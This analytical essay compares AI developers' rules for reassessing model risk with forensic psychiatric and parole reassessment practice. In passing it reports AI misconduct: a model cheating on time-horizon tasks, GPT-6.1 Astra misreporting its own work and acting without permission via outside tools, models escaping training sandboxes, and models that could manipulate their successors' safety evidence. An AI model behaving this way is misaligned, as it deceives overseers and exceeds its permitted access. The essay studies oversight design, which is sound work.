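Three models that Anthropic released in the summer of 2026 show how it decides whether a change is significant. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, released between Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5, did not advance the company's frontier, so Anthropic used findings about a stronger earlier model to put an upper bound on the risk they could pose. It concluded that Mythos 5, released in June, was its most capable model on tests relevant to autonomous action, modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Because it had no stronger model to rely on, Anthropic evaluated the threshold for automated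 AI research again directly.

Relying on a stronger model's assessment saves a lot of work, because if that model cannot do something dangerous, a weaker one probably can't either. This reasoning holds only if the weaker model is weaker in every respect that matters. It also covers only what models can do, not how they behave, because alignment does not consistently rise or fall with capability. Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic assessed its alignment properties as slightly weaker.

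How large a change appears depends on which models are used for comparison. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model is the most capable in the Sonnet line and poses a very low alignment risk, though a higher one than previous Sonnet models. However, it did not advance the frontier set by the company's stronger Opus and Mythos models.

The hardest case was Claude Opus 5, in July. It did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons, and slightly better on some, such as a set of virology questions with images (0.59 versus 0.56). Anthropic still concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this area. Because Opus 5 did not advance the frontier, the company ran only automated tests in this area. It did not hold expert red-teaming sessions, in which specialists try to draw out dangerous help,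 or run uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance.

This may well have been the right call, since a 3-point lead on one question set is weak evidence of greater danger. But when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5, the baseline, did not cross its threshold for helping to develop novel weapons, it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Finding that a new model is no stronger than its baseline is much less reassuring if the baseline only just stayed below the threshold. A smaller difference should therefore prompt a full set of tests when the baseline is closer to the threshold.

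### Small changes that add up

A single comparison can miss a long series of small improvements. For example, a developer might release ten updates that each raise effective compute by 15 percent.

| Update | Compared with the previous update | Compared with the last full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 times | 1.15 times |
| 5 | 1.15 times | 2.01 times |
| 9 | 1.15 times | 3.52 times |
| 10 | 1.15 times | 4.05 times |

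A rule that requires reassessment after a fourfold change will never require one if it compares each model only with the one before, however many updates follow. If the rule instead compares each model with the last one fully assessed, it requires reassessment at the tenth update. A twofold threshold measured the same way requires it at the fifth.

Anthropic's 2025 policy used the last comprehensively tested model as the baseline until the next round of comprehensive testing, so small improvements added up. Version 3.0 also kept the baseline fixed between Risk Reports. Since version 3.3, any public analysis can move it. If the company released ten models in a row, each slightly better than the last and each with a short risk analysis in its system card, it could reasonably conclude that none was significantly more capable than all those already analysed, and it would never owe an update outside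 the regular cycle.

The harm is limited because the next regular Risk Report covers all the public models anyway, and each model in the series would have had some analysis of its own. The remaining danger is that the company justifies each light analysis by the model's similarity to the one before, until the latest model is far ahead of the last one that experts examined in person. One such step, like Opus 5, matters little, but after ten the company would be relying on expert findings about a very different model.

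Anthropic has used a fixed baseline elsewhere. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. With a fixed baseline, small improvements add up until they trigger a report. The drawback is that eventually every new frontier model will exceed the baseline, and the magnitude trigger will then become a rule to assess them all. That seems reasonable for a report on sabotage by the company's most capable systems.

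Clinicians face the same difficulty with patients who deteriorate slowly. Comparing a patient with his usual presentation works well if he becomes hostile overnight, but if he becomes a little more hostile each month, the staff's idea of what is usual for him changes too. Four successive updates that each add 2 points raise his score by 8, even if no single update looks important. The best baseline is the rating used for the last decision, such as the one that justified his current leave, because that is the decision a new assessment might overturn.

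If a fixed baseline rating is 3 points too high, every later comparison with it will seem to show a 3-point improvement that never happened. The clinician therefore also needs to know how much two ratings can differ by error alone.

### The reliable change index

Psychologists use the reliable change index to decide whether the difference between two scores is larger than measurement error would easily produce. Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax set out the usual version in 1991 for patients in psychotherapy. It needs only the standard deviation of the scores, s, and the reliability of the test, r, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people.

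The typical error in one score is s√(1 − r). A difference between two scores contains the errors of both, which raises the typical error to s√(2(1 − r)). About 95 percent of differences caused by error alone fall within 1.96 times that amount, so the smallest reliable change is

1.96 × s × √(2(1 − r))

With a standard deviation of 6 and a reliability of 0.85, the typical error in the difference between two scores is about 3.3 points. The smallest reliable change is about 6.4 points, and a smaller difference may be error. This threshold depends heavily on how consistent the ratings are.

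| Reliability | Smallest reliable change (standard deviation of 6) |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9.1 points |
| 0.85 | 6.4 points |
| 0.95 | 3.7 points |

These are large differences for an instrument like the HCR-20. Researchers who add up its twenty factors usually score each from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 40, but the ten historical factors hardly ever improve. At a reliability of 0.85, a patient would have to lose 7 of the 20 points available on the other ten factors to show reliable improvement.

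Blanchard's 2013 study applied this kind of test to the HCR-20's dynamic scales and to the START, and only 5 to 7 percent of repeat ratings exceeded the limit. About 5 percent would exceed a 95 percent limit through error alone, even if nobody in the study had changed.

Many of the patients and offenders had probably improved slightly. Errors should raise scores about as often as they lower them, but at the shorter intervals clinical scores improved considerably more often than they worsened. The index is poor at detecting small changes in individuals. With the same standard deviation and reliability as before, someone whose true score has risen by 4 points will show a difference of more than 6.4 points only 23 percent of the time.

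The 95 percent limit protects researchers from claiming a change that did not happen, but for a hospital using the index to decide when to reassess a patient, missing a real change is usually the greater risk. The hospital could use an 80 percent limit instead, which in this example is 4.2 points. One unchanged patient in five would then be reassessed unnecessarily, but the chance of catching a true rise of 4 points would double to about 47 percent. The hospital could still require the 95 percent limit before moving a patient to lower security because his score has fallen.

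The index is also hard to use as a trigger because nobody can calculate it until the second rating exists. If that rating is a full HCR-20, the reassessment has already taken place. The index works better as a trigger with the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression, which is brief enough for staff to complete often. Anthropic likewise used automated tests in its old preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed the longer tests.

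### Category boundaries

Many decisions depend on which side of a boundary a score falls, so a small change can matter more than a large one. On PATTERN's scale for men's general reoffending, medium risk runs from 40 to 54 points. A man with 44 points loses 7 when he turns 30 and becomes low risk. Another man who lowered his score from 54 to 40 by completing programmes and staying out of trouble would still be medium risk, even though his score fell by 14 points, twice as much.

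A loss of 7 points generally moves men who start between 40 and 46 into the low category and leaves those who start between 47 and 54 in the same category. The category affects how quickly a prisoner can earn credit towards release, so the two groups are treated very differently after the same change. A rule that required reassessment only when a prisoner's category changed would not cover a man who fell from 54 to 40, even though losing one more point could move him into the low category.

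Frequent recalculation solves this for PATTERN. With an HCR-20 or a full set of AI evaluations, it would make more sense to require reassessment after a small change near a boundary, but only after a large one far from it.

AI developers' benchmarks also have cutoffs that a small difference in score can cross. In its tests of Opus 5, Anthropic treated a score above 0.80 on either of two long virology tasks as notable, and the model scored 0.802 on one and 0.872 on the other. Little should depend on whether the first score was 0.802 or 0.798, and in this case little did, because Anthropic already applied its safeguards for known biological weapons to the model as a precaution.

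### Errors in AI change scores

AI change scores are in some ways much more reliable than clinicians' ratings, because developers can run a model as many times as they like under identical conditions. But two results from 2026 show how uncertain these scores can be.

In June, METR published estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The estimates were 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated, and METR did not regard them as robust. If the developer's last fully tested model had a horizon of 10 hours, and its rule required new tests after a fourfold increase, it would have to run them under the middle estimate, a sevenfold increase, but not under the lowest. The highest estimate exceeds the lowest by a larger factor than horizons would grow in a year and a half if they doubled every four months.

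The disagreement is about what should count as success, so more runs would not settle it. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task as set, which supports the low estimate. But it may have shown that it can find and exploit flaws in a system, which is itself a dangerous ability and a reason not to find the low estimate reassuring. A rule based on time horizons has to specify in advance how cheating is scored, or the developer can choose the scoring after seeing the results.

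The other result comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network for the model to attack. The newer checkpoint finished the range in 6 of 10 runs and the older one in 3 of 10. But if the two versions were equally good, and nine of the twenty runs succeeded, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37 percent of the time.

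This uncertainty comes from having few runs, so a tester can reduce it by doing more. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise from 30 to 60 percent, the institute would need about 42 runs of each version. Long simulated attacks take a lot of computation, but they can be repeated, whereas a clinician cannot rate the same patient 42 times in one day. Even without more runs, a result like this is a good reason to investigate, because newer versions are usually better and missing an improvement in hacking ability could lead to serious harm.

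Ordinary reporting practices can also distort comparisons. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 5 from different points in training and reported the highest score on each biological evaluation. This is a cautious way to estimate the most the model could do, but it measures change poorly. If testers try three snapshots of one model and eight of an equally good one, the second model's highest score will be higher on average by luck alone. The average gap will be more than half the standard deviation of the error in a single score. A fair comparison requires testing the same number of snapshots of each model.

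The choice of statistic also matters, because two models can look the same on one measure and clearly different on another from the same test. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic had previously reported how well a model predicted the properties of all the sequences and how good its single best design was. It then found that accuracy on the top 5 percent of sequences and the quality of the median design better distinguished its most recent models.

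### Numbers or judgement

The main advantage of a number is that someone else can check it. An auditor with access to the records can determine whether a model exceeded a fourfold limit and whether tests followed, much as the Government Accountability Office could count late reassessments in federal prisons. The developer also commits to the number before it knows the result, when it has less reason to be lenient with itself. Outsiders without access to the records gain less from a compute multiple, because they can estimate how much hardware a company used but not how much its algorithms improved.

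The main disadvantage of a compute multiple is that effective compute is a proxy that misses new tools, further tuning and changes in behaviour. Anthropic has found that specific testing methods can become outdated as research develops, and it now considers it impossible to specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. These are good reasons not to rely on a compute multiple alone.

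Numerical thresholds also require judgement. Under one of Anthropic's remaining numerical rules, the company will treat its threshold for automated research as crossed if AI appears to have doubled the rate of AI progress. In February 2026, the policy described this as compressing two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it revised the definition again to exclude cases in which overall progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI tools. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

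Assessors using judgement can consider what a numerical threshold leaves out, including evidence that nobody anticipated when writing the rule. But their judgement is hard for outsiders to check. A reader of the Opus 5 system card can see that the model matched or beat Mythos 5 on some tests, and read Anthropic's reasons for thinking Mythos 5 stronger, but cannot easily tell whether another team with the same evidence would have agreed. GovAI observes that Risk Reports still depend largely on what the company reports about itself. Anthropic has acknowledged that ruling out one of its earlier research thresholds had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

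Numerical thresholds and judgement work best together when the thresholds set a minimum number of reassessments and judgement can only add more. Anthropic's 2025 policy worked this way. The fourfold and six-month limits applied automatically, and the responsible officer could order comprehensive tests earlier but could not waive them. Under the current policy, the company judges whether an analysis is needed. HCR-20 guidance is closer to the 2025 policy, because a clinician who notices an important change can reassess a patient early, but noticing no change is not a reason to skip the scheduled review.

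Anthropic could restore a minimum without trusting effective compute as much as it once did. It could run a set of automated tests in the areas of greatest concern, with scoring fixed in advance, and compare each new model with the last one that experts examined in person. A difference larger than the measurement error would then require the full tests, whatever the company thought of the model overall. The extra work would probably be modest, because at ninefold growth a year, even the old fourfold limit would have required full tests fewer than twice a year.

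## Reassessment before release and before a new deployment

A patient or a model can pose a different risk without having changed. A man who leaves a locked ward can buy alcohol and visit the brother he once attacked, and a language model with a web browser can carry out plans it could previously only write down. The last assessment may still describe the man or the model correctly, but it was made for different surroundings. Rules usually deal with this by requiring a decision on whether to allow the release or deployment before it happens.

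### One patient, one day, two ratings

Clinicians use the HCR-20 both in institutions and in the community, according to Simon Fraser University's *HCR-20 (Version 3)*. Minoudis and colleagues explain that its five risk management items concern how the person is expected to function under the plans for his future. The items cover professional services, living situation, personal support, response to treatment or supervision, and stress or coping. On the *HCR V3 Rating Sheet* (2013), the risk management scale has a box for marking the context as "In" or "Out", but the clinical scale does not.

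The difference makes sense because an assessor can judge whether a patient has had violent thoughts in recent months without knowing where he will live next, but needs to know this to rate his future living situation. On a ward, the hospital supplies his housing, medication and supervision, so several of the five items will probably look good. Using those ratings to judge his risk outside the hospital would count services he is about to lose.

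A clinician might rate a patient twice on the same day, once assuming he stays on the ward for another six months and once assuming he returns to the flat he used to share with a drug dealer. The clinician scores each item from 0 (not present) to 2 (present).

| Risk management item | In hospital | In the old flat |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services and plans | 0 | 1 |
| Living situation | 0 | 2 |
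| Personal support | 1 | 1 |
| Treatment or supervision response | 0 | 1 |
| Stress or coping | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 7 |

His historical and clinical ratings are the same in both cases. If his social worker finds him a place in a staffed hostel, his living situation might fall to 0 and his stress to 1, lowering the second total to 4. If the hostel then gives the bed to someone else, the total goes back to 7. Neither change results from anything the patient did. A rating for the community therefore depends on a particular release plan, and losing an important part of that plan is a good reason to reassess.

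Separate ratings do not completely remove the influence of the ward. The clinical items include response to treatment, and a patient may have taken every tablet because a nurse handed it to him and watched him swallow it. A clinician who carries a good rating on this item over to the community assumes that he will take his medication without supervision.

The *Introduction to the Special Issue of the HCR-20 Version 3* describes a test of a German draft of the HCR-20's third version, in which five psychologists each rated the same 30 cases after a two-day workshop. They agreed slightly more about the future than about the past. Average agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for the risk management items, which concern the future, 0.66 for the clinical items and 0.65 for the historical ones. This is reassuring about consistency, but the psychologists all worked from the same case material.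 In practice, two clinicians may have different information about whether a hostel place is secure.

### Parole, leave and discharge

Psychologists at California's Board of Parole Hearings write a comprehensive risk assessment before a prisoner's first parole hearing. They use the HCR-20 and rate the prisoner's risk of violence after release as low, moderate or high. The board treats the report as current for three years and needs a new one for any later hearing.

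This age limit makes a practical difference mainly when the board brings a hearing forward. The shortest wait after a denial is three years, and the psychologist finishes the report before the hearing, so that report is always out of date by the next scheduled hearing. But a prisoner who gets an early hearing because his circumstances have changed may face a report that is almost three years old and describes him before the change. The panel can question him and read his recent disciplinary record, but it may not have a new professional judgement of his risk.

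Three years is long compared with the six months after which accuracy fell in the HCR-20 research on forensic inpatients. The comparison is rough, because prisoners who have served decades may change more slowly than patients with schizophrenia. The limit is also measured at the hearing rather than at release. After a panel grants parole, the board has up to 120 days to review the decision, and in murder cases the governor has another 30 days. A housing plan that was firm at the hearing could be five months old when the prisoner needs it.

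The Parole Board for England and Wales decides whether a life prisoner still needs to be in prison for the protection of the public. Its evidence includes a report from the probation officer who would supervise him if released. The report sets out where he would live, how he would be supervised and which licence conditions would apply, so it covers many of the same topics as the HCR-20's ratings for the community. The Parole Board Rules have no equivalent of California's three-year limit, but a panel that considers the evidence out of date can ask for a new report and adjourn.

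Forensic hospitals in England release patients in stages. A patient usually starts with escorted leave in the hospital grounds, then moves on to unescorted leave in town, overnight stays and finally conditional discharge. The clinician in charge of his care authorises the leave. If a court has added a restriction order to protect the public from serious harm, the Justice Secretary must also consent. Nurses usually check the patient's mental state again just before he goes out, and they can cancel the trip. The hospital relies on this brief check together with a full assessment that may be months old.

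Some releases do not depend on a completed reassessment. Prisoners serving fixed sentences in US federal prisons leave when the sentence ends, even if staff have not completed the reviews due every 90 days in its final year.

### Before public release

Public release is the most common point at which AI developers' policies require a risk assessment. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers significant changes to how an existing model is deployed, such as publishing its weights or adding major features, if those changes make the earlier reports inapplicable.

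Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached a critical capability level, the company's term for a capability threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. It has the same advantage as the box on the HCR-20 sheet, because reviewers must know the setting before they can judge the argument.

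In September 2026, a pre-release gate led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi) quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. These faults matter most when a model has tools and nobody is watching each step, so it was right to test for them before release.

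This is good evidence that an internal test can stop a launch. It is weaker evidence about how strict the release standard is, because OpenAI gave up less than it might have by withholding the model. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was less than a month old, and the company hoped to train later models from the same base. A harder test would be whether OpenAI would withhold a model that was much better than anything on the market and failed by a small margin.

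### Before internal use

A developer usually uses a new model inside the company before releasing it. This resembles a patient's first short leave, except that each step of leave gives the patient somewhat more freedom than the last, whereas internal use can expose a company to risks that public release does not. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's practices, notes that employees can give models access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. A member of the public who chats with the same model does not give it this access.

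Anthropic points out that models used heavily inside AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence used to judge whether those successors are safe. Misuse by outsiders is a smaller concern during internal use, because only employees have access. A developer therefore needs to assess each setting separately rather than treat internal use as a milder form of release.

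OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages called research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, models work in sandboxes (closed computing environments), and OpenAI believes training should take place without live internet access. During deployment, the company relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

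Forensic clinicians know that good behaviour on a locked ward is partly due to confinement, and the same is true of a model's good behaviour in a sandbox. OpenAI has to decide whether a model can be trusted with internet access using evidence from a setting without it. Simulated websites and messages can help if the model doesn't recognise them as simulations.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework extends its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment only for models that reach its critical levels for automated AI research. Reaching other critical levels, such as those for biological or cyber misuse, leads to a review before external launch.

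Anthropic's rule on riskier internal models, by contrast, allows employees to use a model before the company publishes an analysis of it. Anthropic has 30 days to publish after it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. The officer responsible for the policy must still approve relevant deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments.

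If Anthropic starts using a high-risk internal model between two regular Risk Reports, the policy also requires the next report to explain how Anthropic made the decision and whether that decision still looks reasonable. A hospital that reviewed leave decisions only afterwards would learn from its mistakes but have no protection against the first one.

### Before new tools or more autonomy

Reassessing a model only when it moves between broad stages can miss changes within a stage. During internal deployment, an employee might first ask a model to summarise documents and later allow it to edit the company's code overnight. The stage and the model's weights are the same, but the model can now do far more damage. OpenAI says it evaluates whether its protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. If applied strictly, this would require reassessment whenever access grew significantly.

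Anthropic's one trigger based directly on autonomy requires its Risk Reports to include any internal model that it is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The company can apply this rule without deciding whether the model is more capable than its predecessors, because the trigger depends on the work it gives the model. The rule could apply earlier, though. A model that does 90 percent of a research project alone and waits for a person to approve the rest would fall outside the minimum requirement, although Anthropic could still include it because of its risks.

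*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable new model to help improve future models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the responsible authority could extend the period. The wait would give human researchers time to examine the model before it speeds up the development of its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research once it has cleared the model for internal use.

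A wait is useful only if someone finishes assessing the model during it. Under Anthropic's present policy, the 14 days could pass without any public analysis, because even if the company determined on the first day that the model posed much greater risks, the analysis would not be due until day 30. The policy also asks outside reviewers of a Risk Report for comments within 30 days of receiving it. Fourteen days is probably enough for internal tests but too short for outsiders to influence the outcome. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for the analysis and the outside review, one after the other, and for a decision that takes account of both.

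### Before training

Before training starts, there is no model to test, whereas forensic practice always has a person to assess. An assessment at this stage therefore has to rely on earlier models and the training plan. The main questions are whether the training tasks will reward bad behaviour, whether the sandbox will contain the model and whether someone could steal the finished weights.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well. A developer can pause such a run and test a saved version of the model, so the reassessment can use direct evidence that isn't available before the model is first trained.

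According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation should cover alignment, containment and live monitoring. A member of another team then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. This is useful because people who have spent months preparing a run may overlook reasons to stop it. Forensic hearings often include a similar challenge when the patient's side commissions its own expert.

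OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. An aircraft engineer knows how each part fails and can calculate the risk of several failing together, but nobody has a comparable account of how a model comes to deceive. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning and left out deployment. The three stages OpenAI described in November filled part of this gap.

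*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed making risk assessments a legal requirement. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as public release.

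Anthropic applied part of this to itself. It delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, from November to January to improve alignment and the protection of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company plans to wait longer if the improvements are not good enough in January. It also now assesses the safety of major new algorithms before adding them to training. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

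The main reason to require an assessment before training is that a model could be stolen or escape before release. A stolen model can do harm even if its developer never deploys it, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 showed that models can get out of a sandbox during training. An assessment at public release comes too late to prevent either. But an assessment before training is mostly a forecast. Developers cannot confidently predict what a larger model will be able to do, so regulators might block harmless runs if they are strict or approve dangerous ones if they are lenient. The security of the weights and the sandbox is easier to check in advance, and requiring only that would still be worthwhile.

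thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory assessments but doubts that a law could specify them in a way that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's Senate Bill 53 alongside its own policy. The objection is strong against a rule that only requires a document. It has less force if outside testers have access to the model and a regulator can refuse permission, since a company would then have to deceive people who could check its claims.

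### The same weights in a different harness

A model's surroundings affect its capabilities as well as its opportunities to act. The software around a model, called a harness, controls what information the model sees, stores information for later use and carries out the model's actions. A good harness can make a model much more capable without changing its weights.

Suppose a developer tests one model twice on the same day with the same set of hacking tasks. The model completes 45 percent of the tasks in a harness that shows it only its most recent steps, and 70 percent in one that also keeps notes on everything it has tried.

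Both scores are valid. The lower one is better for comparing the model with others run in the same plain harness, but a risk assessment depends on what the model can do with good support, which the higher score measures better. If the developer had set a threshold of 50 percent and run only the first test, it would have wrongly placed the model below the threshold.

The two HCR-20 ratings in the invented example also describe the same patient on the same day. His skills were the same in both, and only his stresses and opportunities differed. The model's measured ability, however, changes with the harness and tools. A report on a model should therefore state which harness and tools the testers used, just as the HCR-20 sheet records the context.

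No major framework lists a change of harness as a trigger for reassessment, so whether such a change requires one depends on how each framework defines a new deployment. The table covers the case of a developer that gives an already released model a much better harness.

| Rule | Would the new harness require reassessment? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Yes, if it is a significant new feature and the old reports no longer reasonably apply |
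| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Unclear, because the rule concerns later versions of a model with better performance |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Probably not outside the regular cycle, because the public trigger applies when the company deploys a more capable model |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the developer has reason to think it materially undermines the earlier justification |
| California Senate Bill 53 | Probably not, because the model itself has not been substantially modified |

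OpenAI's wording and the EU Code's handle this case best because they tie reassessment to whether the earlier assessment still holds. Wording that depends on the release of a new model or version lets a developer treat a large jump in ability as an ordinary software update. Anthropic's next regular Risk Report would still cover the model, but the report could be up to six months away.

None of these gates works well when customers build the harness. A company that buys access to a model can connect it to new tools at any time, and the developer may not know. By contrast, a parolee who wants to move house generally needs his probation officer's permission. Developers could similarly require approval for the riskiest combinations, such as running a model unsupervised on power-grid software. For everything else, developers assessing a model before release have to assume a better harness than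 any they have built.

### Staged release and recall

The assessment required before release or deployment can be less strict if the people in charge can reverse the decision. Forensic services rely heavily on this. In England and Wales, the Justice Secretary can recall conditionally discharged patients to hospital and life prisoners on licence to prison. Recall doesn't undo harm already done, and the police have to find the person first, but it limits how long a mistaken release can last.

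Except in emergencies, the authorities also need current medical evidence to recall a discharged patient to hospital. In *Kay v. United Kingdom* (1994), the European Commission of Human Rights found a violation of the right to liberty because the Home Secretary had recalled a patient without such evidence. A developer does not need current evidence to withdraw a model, because the model has no right to liberty. Customers may lose money, but the developer can act first and investigate afterwards.

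Developers can withdraw a model quickly if they run it on their own computers. OpenAI has built a system that, according to IT之家, can stop further output from its research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. Police cannot return a patient to hospital that fast. But the figure applies to internal research, and switching off a public service that hospitals and banks depend on would be a much harder decision.

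Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot retrieve every copy. Suppose a release assessment misses a dangerous ability that causes harm at a steady rate. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws access after a month, the harm lasts one month. If people can keep using published weights for three years, it lasts 36 months. To keep the expected harm equal, an assessment before publishing weights would have to miss such abilities one thirty-sixth as often as an assessment before a hosted release. Publishing weights also lets outside researchers study the model and build defences with it, so the longer period of harm is a reason for a stricter assessment rather than a ban.

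The stricter reassessment before a developer publishes a model's weights also has to cover every setting at once, because other people then decide whether to add a browser or fine-tune the model. With a hosted model, the developer can reassess before it adds a browser or allows fine-tuning. OpenAI's 2025 framework rightly treats the release of weights as a change of deployment, even when the model has been available online for months.

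Staged release also produces evidence that no assessment in the old setting could supply. For example, an hour alone in town shows whether a patient stays out of the pub. But a short record of success supports only a modest conclusion. A patient with a 14 percent chance of getting into trouble on each trip would still complete 20 trips without an incident about 5 percent of the time. Twenty good trips therefore rule out, with the usual 95 percent confidence, only risks above roughly 14 percent per trip.

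A developer can collect a much longer record by releasing a model to a small group first. After 3,000 tasks without a serious problem, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.1 percent per task. That limit would be very good for a patient on leave, but at that rate a model that handles a million tasks a day would cause 1,000 serious problems daily. The early users may also be more careful than the public, and the model could behave well until someone created a situation that none of them had.

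A developer should expand access to a model in steps and reassess the evidence before each one, as forensic hospitals do with patients' leave. The steps should reflect changes in setting as well as the number of users, because a developer learns little from ten thousand more chat users about the risks of giving the same model control of a computer.

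## New information about an unchanged person or model

Most of the rules described so far are triggered by a change in the person, the model or the surroundings. An assessment can also prove wrong when none of these has changed. A witness may admit that she lied about a prisoner's past violence, or testers may find a prompt that gets a model past its refusals. The prisoner and the model are as dangerous as before, but people now know more about them. If a rule requires reassessment after a "change", someone has to decide whether such a discovery counts.

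### Early parole hearings in California

Under section 3041.5 of California's Penal Code, the parole board may bring a hearing forward when "a change in circumstances or new information" makes it reasonably likely that public and victim safety does not require the full wait. A prisoner who becomes paralysed can cite a change in circumstances, and one who finds another man's disciplinary record in his file can cite new information.

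After their first parole hearing, prisoners in California can petition at any time to have the next one held earlier, according to the Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Parole advancement hearings* (2026). A deputy commissioner reads the petition, the prison records, the last decision and any statement from the victim, then decides only whether to move the full hearing to an earlier date. If the petition succeeds, the hearing may follow within four to six months, according to *Advancing a Person’s Next Parole Suitability Hearing Date*, a guide from the state's corrections department (CDCR).

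Each prisoner gets only one petition every three years, and a court can overturn the board's decision only for a "manifest abuse of discretion". The three-year limit works badly for new information, which can turn up at any time. A prisoner who loses a weak petition in January and learns in March that a key witness lied has to wait almost three years to petition again. The board can review the case on its own initiative, and it does so mostly for unexpected developments that the other routes do not cover, but the prisoner cannot require it to.

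The board also automatically reviews many prisoners eleven months after a three-year denial, but it excludes anyone whose latest risk rating was high. This focuses the reviews on the prisoners most likely to be released. However, if a high rating rests on a false report, the error keeps the prisoner out of the review, and he has to find the mistake and petition.

Early hearings are hard on victims' families. The California Assembly's bill analysis, *AB 2232* (2026), includes a prosecutor's account of a family who expected five years without a hearing after a denial in 2023. Two years later they had to prepare for another hearing, which also ended in a denial. The original bill would have abolished early hearings, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2232* (2026). Legislators amended it to require annual figures on them instead, and a committee shelved it in August 2026. The state does not yet collect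 all of those figures, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often new information leads to an earlier hearing or to release.

A second bill would have removed new information as a ground for an early hearing in some cases. According to CalMatters' summary, the board would have had to refuse an early hearing for certain crimes against children unless there was clear and convincing evidence of "a material and substantial change in circumstances". A prisoner whose rating turned out to rest on someone else's record would arguably have failed this test, because only the information had changed. The bill's author cancelled a committee hearing in April, and LegiScan's *CA AB2342* (2026) lists no later action.

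### How the US Supreme Court relied on early review

The chance of an early parole hearing has helped states defend longer intervals between ordinary ones. The US Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, including those that increase the punishment for a crime after it was committed. Two prisoners argued that longer intervals between parole hearings increased their punishment in this way.

When Jose Ramon Morales committed his second murder, in 1980, California law entitled him to a parole hearing every year once he became eligible. In 1981 the state let its parole board wait up to three years between hearings in cases with more than one killing, if the board found no reasonable prospect of parole in the meantime. In *California Department of Corrections et al. v. Morales* (1995), the US Supreme Court upheld the change by seven votes to two.

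Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that the law created only a speculative risk of longer imprisonment. One of his reasons was that nothing in the record suggested that a prisoner whose circumstances changed drastically would be unable to get an expedited hearing, which would "remove any possibility of harm". The evidence for this was thin. A California court had suggested that the board could advance a hearing, and the corrections department's brief said that the board considered such requests on their merits. Thomas added that a delayed hearing might not delay release, because release often came years after a finding of suitability, and the board could take into account that a prisoner had been suitable earlier.

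Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Souter, objected that the statute gave prisoners no right to raise changed circumstances and no way to challenge a decision to skip hearings. He argued that the board would sometimes make mistakes and had an interest in reducing its own workload. Because nobody could get parole without a hearing, he reasoned, some people would almost inevitably stay in prison longer. He thought the majority was the side speculating, about how accurate the board's predictions were and about a remedy the law did not mention.

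The Court went further in *Garner v. Jones* (2000). Georgia's parole board had extended the maximum gap between reviews for life prisoners from three years to eight. Its policy allowed earlier reviews after a change in circumstances or on new information, but the appeals court had given the policy little weight because nobody could enforce it and the board could easily drop it. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion held that the policy should be considered, and presumed that the board would follow it. A prisoner could still try to prove from the board's actual practice that the longer interval would keep him in prison longer.

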